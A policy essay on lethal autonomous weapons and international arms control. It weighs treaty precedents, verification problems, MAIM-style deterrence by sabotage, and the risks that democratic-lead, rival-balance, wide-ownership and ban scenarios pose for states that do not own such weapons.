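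Stigma can also fade in countries that once accepted it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. All five border Russia, which has never joined and had shown in Ukraine how useful minefields could be. Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, though the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal.

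Five departures from a treaty with more than 160 members are not a collapse. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. The five states gave public notice and waited the required six months, so they still took the treaty seriously as law. But they were the members for whom the rule had become a burden. Minor suggests that such moves may be more about signalling than strategy, and argues that mines have very little military value. If she is right, the withdrawals are still worrying for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because governments gave up a well-established rule to regain a weapon of doubtful use. They would probably abandon a new rule faster if it denied them a weapon they thought could stop an invasion.

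### Do the rules matter if the owners stay out?

Horowitz, whose theory of diffusion predicts which armed forces adopt a new technology, sees a widening gap between talks focused on the risks of military AI and armies rushing to adopt it. After the February summit, he warned that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" (quoted in Hiebert). The difference in pace supports his warning. States have discussed these weapons in the CCW since 2014 and may have a document in 2028, while Ukraine and Russia typically counter each other's new weapons within months. A definition negotiated over three years could be out of date before it takes effect.

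Minor accepts that the United States and Russia will not join a treaty soon, but argues that one would help anyway. It would give other states a clear standard for judging the two countries. Members would also understand one another's weapons better, which should reduce the risk of a fast automated system starting an unwanted fight. Hiebert wants middle powers to agree on a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers also value non-binding guidance, because it can influence behaviour and prepare the way for later law.

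The landmine treaty supports Minor's view on production and trade, and Horowitz's view on what states do in a major war. The trade effect may help a state without autonomous weapons. If most European manufacturers could not sell weapons that find and attack people, a small country's neighbour would have fewer places to buy them. The neighbour could still buy from a country outside the treaty, as Libyan factions and others have bought drones. China and Turkey have large drone industries. Minor's argument about accidents is weaker while the owners stay out of the treaty, because the most dangerous accidents would involve their forces.

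States that own autonomous weapons can also make rules without the majority that don't. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During the 2026 conference, American officials said that human control over autonomous weapons had come up in that week's meetings between Xi and Trump. An understanding between the two governments could restrain more autonomous weapons than a treaty among a hundred states that have few or none. States without the weapons could benefit but would have little part in writing it, though it might use some wording from their years of work in Geneva.

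### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

An antipersonnel mine is a physical object that inspectors can count and watch a government destroy. A mine dug up in a field is evidence that somebody laid it, and its markings often show who made it. The landmine treaty therefore relies on little formal verification. Members report on their stockpiles every year, and researchers and mine-clearance teams find many of the violations.

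Whether a drone is autonomous depends mostly on its software and orders, as with Anduril's Altius. An inspector might find in the morning that a drone needs a human's approval to attack, and the army could install different software that afternoon. Watching a drone fight does not show whether it is autonomous either, because one that keeps going after losing its radio link may have chosen its own target or may be following one that a pilot marked seconds earlier. UN investigators had wreckage to study from Libya, but nobody has publicly resolved whether Turkish drones attacked on their own there in 2020.

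Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record the evidence for each attack, such as what the operator saw and when they gave the order. It would keep the record and give an international body only a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. If somebody later questioned an attack, the army would have to produce the record. Inspectors would recalculate the hash, and a mismatch would show that someone had changed the record.

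Inspectors could check a sample of attacks instead of every one. Suppose an army carried out 10,000 attacks in a year and the software chose the target in 1% of them. If inspectors picked 300 records at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The calculation assumes that the records are complete and true. A hash proves only that nobody has altered a record since the army submitted it, so an army could fake the operator's order or leave out an attack. The army would also have to show outsiders footage that might reveal how its sensors work. Even accurate records might reveal little about human control. Minor cites reports that Israel's AI systems in Gaza generated targets so quickly that the people approving them could hardly have given each one real thought. Records of those approvals would still show a human decision for each target.

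Limits on hardware would be easier to verify. The ICRC wants to restrict how long autonomous weapons operate, how large an area they cover and what they can attack. Inspectors can measure battery life and range, which limit the time and the area. But a limit on batteries would also apply to piloted drones, which Ukraine and many other countries would refuse to give up.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a broad limit of this kind in 1987. They banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads, because inspectors could identify a type of missile more easily than the warhead inside it. They destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019. Each government accepted the inspections because it wanted the other's missiles gone. A state without autonomous weapons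 has none to give up in return, so it would need at least two rival owners to want inspections for reasons of their own.

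## Which is safer: a few owners, many owners or a ban?

Two rival owners would accept inspectors only if both thought limits were safer than an open race, and many people doubt that limits are safer. Some want democracies to take and keep the lead, some want rivals to hold one another in check, some want the weapons to spread so widely that no state can bully another, and some want a treaty against the most dangerous kinds. The table gives rough judgments of how each arrangement would change four dangers, compared with an open race between a few great powers.

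| | Domination by one state | War between rivals | Accidental escalation | Use by terrorists or tyrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies lead | Less likely by an autocracy, more likely by the leader | More likely while the lead is growing | Less likely once the lead is secure | Foreign tyrants get fewer weapons, but a leader could become one |
| Rivals in balance | Less likely | Depends on how well each can watch the other | More likely in a crisis | Little change |
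| Many owners | Least likely | Fewer conquests, perhaps more raids | Most likely | Most likely |
| Ban or limits | Less likely, unless an owner cheats or stays out | Less likely | Less likely | Somewhat less likely |

### A lead held by democracies

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a plan for a democratic lead. He imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", of whom 10 million work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on inventing weapons, and so on. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. That comparison is probably too strong. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a three-year lead would equal about 200 years of ordinary technological progress if research effort doubled every three months. If it doubled every year, the lead would equal about 50 years,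 which would still be enough to win most wars.

Amodei therefore wants democracies to form a coalition. Members would share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence, and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

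A coalition is less likely than a single state to dominate everyone, because its members can object to one another's plans. But their objections would have little effect if one member had nearly all the frontier AI, as the United States would. Amodei writes that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, yet he calls the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government rejected, a good first step.

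Bogosian, who argued against a ban in 2017, later criticized the campaigns for one. He wrote that protest against these weapons happens mostly in liberal democracies, the states whose military strength protects places such as Taiwan and eastern Europe. His main example was Google, which left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, although people fully supervised the strikes that Maven supported. He also thought the campaigns could make a treaty less likely, since Russia and China would have less reason to bargain if they expected Western armies to fall behind anyway. He had no such objection to diplomats quietly seeking a treaty.

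The damage Bogosian feared is hard to find so far. Maven continued without Google, and NATO now uses it. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre's case for a treaty, also replies that no serious campaigner wants one side to give up the weapons alone, because a treaty would bind every party. In practice, though, a treaty would probably bind Belgium and Ireland but not Russia. Bogosian's argument is much stronger against such a treaty than against the one Aguirre has in mind.

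Democracies could also misuse their lead. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* notes that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's AI, and calls it strange to respond by arming the American government. American drones would not help a dissident in Shanghai, but Amodei also worries about people outside China. A bigger problem is that the leading democracy may become an autocracy. If the chance of that were 1% each year, it would be about 26% over 30 years, and the new ruler would inherit the lead.

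To guard against this danger, Amodei proposes that judges or a legal panel control an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law ban their use inside the country, including by the police. These rules would mostly protect Americans. A foreign country that the leader decided to attack would have no court to appeal to.

### Would rivals wait for the lead to be complete?

A government that expects to become helpless has a reason to attack before that happens. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. China and Russia could do far more damage than Iraq or Iran could. Patell and Guest note that estimates of how likely a preventive war over AI would be vary widely.

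Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could avoid this war by offering a deal. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he suggests that once it is clear the United States will win, it should promise to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and others and not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on their own AI. But the offer would come at an awkward time, when China was losing its last chance to attack and had the least power to punish a broken promise.

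Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. Spending a lot of money up front to show good intentions would not work. If avoiding an attack is worth $100 billion to a peaceful leader and $1 trillion to one who intends to conquer everybody, the conqueror would match any sum the peaceful leader was willing to pay. Public promises are only a little better, since a state that dominates the world can tolerate a bad reputation.

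Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a version of Forethought's exposed data centres, in which a country outside American control would host many American AI chips. American companies could keep using the chips over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. However, the chips might be worth too little to deter an ambitious government, and an army able to overpower China could probably seize a foreign data centre too, though it would have to attack both at once, before the host noticed.

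Patell and Guest also revive the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that allow them to fire only at an attacker. These would be ideal for reassuring a neighbour, but someone would have to program them to identify who started a war, and governments rarely agree on that.

Other, weaker measures are available now. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved "members of the armed forces" and lasted more than a week. A one-day attack by machines might meet neither condition.

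These measures need not convince a rival completely. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get one, and a 40% chance that it would use one to crush China. They would then put the risk of being crushed at 10%. If American restraint halved the 40% figure, the risk would fall to 5%, which they might prefer to a war with a nuclear power. Restraint is therefore worth trying, but it would do little to reassure a small state that could not threaten war.

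### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a balance that does not depend on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and it works roughly like this:

1. Rivals watch each other's AI projects with satellites, spies and hackers.
2. If one side appears to be making a bid for dominance, the other quietly damages the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
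3. If that fails, it openly attacks the data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, it bombs them.
5. Both sides expect all this, so neither makes the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and using AI to help inspect projects, so that each side can tell which ones are dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* adds that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down.

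Sabotage can delay a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have created, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Iran replaced them, and 15 years later the two countries bombed its nuclear sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether a state could repeat such sabotage as often as it needed to.

Detection may be the hardest part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a better training method. False alarms would also be common. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5% of years, and spies notice 80% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About 70% of alarms would be false, and each could lead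 to an attack on a country that had made no such bid.

The rivals would also need a red line, a specific act that triggers sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. AI companies improve their models a little at a time, so it would be hard to say which improvement justified an attack. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and Amodei considers it proof that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence". The model may have crossed such a line, yet no government has publicly threatened to sabotage its successors.

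The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* describes the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that the victim might not know who attacked it, and that the attacker could not be sure the sabotage had worked. Nuclear deterrence had fewer of these problems, because a nuclear attack would be obvious and everyone knew roughly what would follow.

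The balance also depends on computer security being strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough to let a rival government break in. That level of security would be hard to arrange on purpose, and AI will probably make security either stronger or weaker. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the balance would be dangerously unstable.

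AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, since a rival with superintelligence might be able to destroy them. That is a good reason to expect threats but not much reason to expect them to keep the peace, which is what the critics mostly doubt. Even if the full system never worked, governments might benefit somewhat from preparing for the danger with hotlines and agreed inspections.

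A balance between the two leading powers may not protect other countries. During the Cold War, American and Soviet forces avoided large-scale combat with each other, but millions of people died in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, in wars where they fought or armed a side. MAIM would target only the most advanced AI, so a regional power could still attack its neighbour with the drones it had. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes extending the system to several sovereign states. This might give middle powers some protection, but it would also increase the number of governments that could start a war over a false alarm.

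### If many states had them

The argument for wide ownership is that no state can dominate the others with a weapon they all have. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, because even a weak state could then deter an attack. Cheap autonomous drones could also help weak states deter attacks, without threatening to destroy cities. Ukraine, with about a quarter of Russia's population, has used drones to stop most Russian advances.

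Autonomous weapons replace soldiers with manufactured goods, so they help a small industrial country against a large one but do much less for a small country without industry. Even the small industrial country gains only if its enemies are slow to copy it. Israel's small population gives it a reason to want such weapons, but Aguirre thinks it would be unwise for Israel to want an unrestricted market in them, since its adversaries could build their own.

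Accidents are the main argument against wide ownership. An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict them can exploit them. Aguirre therefore expects armies to make their weapons less predictable. If two such systems met, they might react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five American missiles and decided, correctly, that it was a false alarm. A machine programmed to respond within seconds might have treated the warning as real.

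Bogosian accepted that escalation would probably get worse but thought people exaggerated the danger. He argued that a country can pay compensation for a destroyed machine but not for a dead soldier. An incident in June 2019 supports him well. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike minutes beforehand, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. But a person made that decision and had most of a day to think about it.

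The number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of owners. Five owners form 10 pairs, and 50 owners form 1,225. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of an accidental clash in a year, the chance of at least one clash would be 1% with five owners and 71% with 50. Most pairs of countries have no quarrel, so the 71% figure is too pessimistic. If each of the 50 had only three likely enemies, there would be 75 dangerous pairs and a 7% chance of at least one clash.

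Most of those clashes would involve small states, but small wars can draw in large ones. Kempkey and colleagues report 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. During the Cold War, no such conflict became a direct war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues think this was partly because leaders had hours to decide and patrons could restrain their client states, and they expect AI to weaken both safeguards.

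Wide ownership would also help armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each success does. They think skills learned in war zones are unlikely to increase the number of attempts but likely to make more of them succeed. Bogosian doubted that terrorists would obtain military targeting software, because it is tied to military electronics, and he noted that Syrian insurgents did not use the US Army's command software. His argument is less convincing now that small commercial firms offer target-recognition modules for ordinary quadcopters.

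Wide ownership therefore protects most against domination but does worst on nearly everything else. Short-range drones may become almost that widely owned anyway, since dozens of states can already make or buy them, so it is more useful to ask how many dangers other states can still limit.

### Aguirre's case for a treaty

Aguirre would ban only some autonomous weapons, starting with small drones that hunt people, because they offer the major powers little military advantage and could kill on a huge scale. Defences against missiles and other machines would probably stay legal, and diplomats would negotiate over the weapons in between. States would also agree on how to trace the permitted weapons and limit their spread, and their armies would invest in defences against the banned ones.

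His strongest numerical argument concerns nuclear war. He says a large one would kill 1 to 7 billion people, and cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for its probability over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, they would add between 500,000 and about 140 million expected deaths. Bogosian replied that conflicts involving states killed some 87,000 people a year at the time. If autonomous weapons cut that by a quarter, they would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years.

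Bogosian's total is a little above Aguirre's lowest figure and less than half a percent of his highest. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of a war that killed 2 billion people from 5% to 5.03%, the added expected deaths would cancel out all the lives they saved. Nobody can measure a change that small, but someone only slightly pessimistic would agree with Aguirre that the risk outweighs the benefit.

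It is less clear that his treaty would remove the risk. The drones he most wants to ban are weapons for massacres and assassinations. A nuclear crisis is more likely to begin with machines that attack ships, aircraft or other machines, and he leaves many of those for later negotiation. The easiest treaty to agree on would therefore do the least about the nuclear risk that dominates his calculation.

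Aguirre also values a treaty on autonomous weapons as practice for governing much more powerful AI. Both problems involve races, secrecy, armed forces and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has drawn up principles for AI, leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so governments never practise settling the disputes that would matter most. He thought no other military use of AI would be so easy to restrict, because autonomous weapons are unpopular and, in 2020, few companies were making money from them.

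### Could a treaty do harm?

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who helped run an online forum where Aguirre posted his essay, were not persuaded by it. Pace thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first very powerful AI would come from scientific or commercial work, for which a weapons treaty would be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that his precedent would matter less in that case. Companies have since built the strongest models mainly for civilian customers, which supports Pace's view, although the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that governments are involved too.

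Pace also doubted that anyone could write a rule that worked. A requirement for human control might be met by someone in an office who presses "confirm" each time without understanding the decision. The text that experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026 has this weakness. Pace worried that governments had limited goodwill for global rules on AI and might use it up on a treaty that achieved little. Aguirre instead expected each agreement to make the next one easier.

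Habryka's objection was broader. International rules have to be simple enough for governments that distrust one another to check, and he thought there were many problems that such rules could not solve. He believed that most regulation does more harm than good, and that people who campaigned for a bad weapons treaty would lose the trust they needed to get good rules on more dangerous AI. He wanted Aguirre's organisation to show where a treaty would backfire before making alarming videos in favour of one.

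Aguirre replied that armies will have some policy on these weapons whatever campaigners do, and that some good policies make sense for a country only if its rivals adopt them too. This is a fair answer to a general suspicion of regulation, but not to Pace's question about the man pressing "confirm".

They also disagreed about the precedents. Aguirre cited the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but Habryka said that legal experts he had interviewed found it hopelessly vague and an obstacle to mining asteroids. Another commenter thought this was an odd way to judge an agreement that two hostile superpowers made five years after the Cuban missile crisis.

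Aguirre's favourite model is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* also cites as a precedent. He credits it with preventing an arms race and sparing the biotechnology industry a terrible reputation. But the ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly employing tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme. A ban on the same model could stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would not help a state find out what its neighbour is building.

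On balance, Aguirre has the better case for limits on weapons that hunt people, since the owners would lose little and everyone would be somewhat safer from massacres. The case for a wide ban depends on whether the owners would join. If they stayed out, a ban would disarm mainly the states least likely to start a war.

### What each arrangement means for a non-owner

A state without lethal autonomous weapons can rarely decide whether a few states own them, many do or they are banned, but it can choose whether to acquire them, ally with an owner, build defences or abstain.

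If a democratic coalition seems likely to win, a democracy without the weapons should probably join early, while it can still use its bases, chips or votes to negotiate good terms. It would have to stop selling sensitive technology to countries outside the coalition and might face Chinese retaliation. An autocracy, or a country whose economy depends on China, has more reason to fear the coalition. Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be "clear", which such a country could easily take as a threat.

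If rival powers balanced each other, a country would gain little influence by buying attack drones. It would gain more from good hackers and spies, because they could detect or disrupt a bid for dominance. A trusted neutral country might also host chips that a leading state placed there as a guarantee of its restraint. Hosting them would be risky, since they would be among the first targets in a war.

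If many states are getting the weapons, defences become urgent. Stopping 10,000 long-range drones with interceptors that cost $3,000 each and succeed 60% of the time would take about 16,700 interceptors, at a cost of $50 million. Radars, crews and warning systems would add a lot to the cost, but even a fairly small country could afford the total. Interceptors would not stop artillery, and they might fail against a swarm designed by a much more advanced AI, so a small country would still want an ally.

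A country that fears invasion could also prepare to field autonomous weapons without yet owning any. It would build piloted drones, train its own software engineers and stock up on motors from more than one supplier. If a war began, it could then add autonomous targeting within weeks or months. This is cheaper than keeping a large arsenal that soon goes out of date, and less alarming to the neighbours, though they may well notice and do the same.

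Abstaining makes most sense under a treaty that the likely attackers have joined, or in a region where nobody expects an invasion. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has relied on regional treaties and friendly powers ever since. Estonia, which borders Russia, could not safely do the same. If a treaty banned drones that hunt people but allowed interceptors, Estonia could comply and still buy as many interceptors as it could afford.
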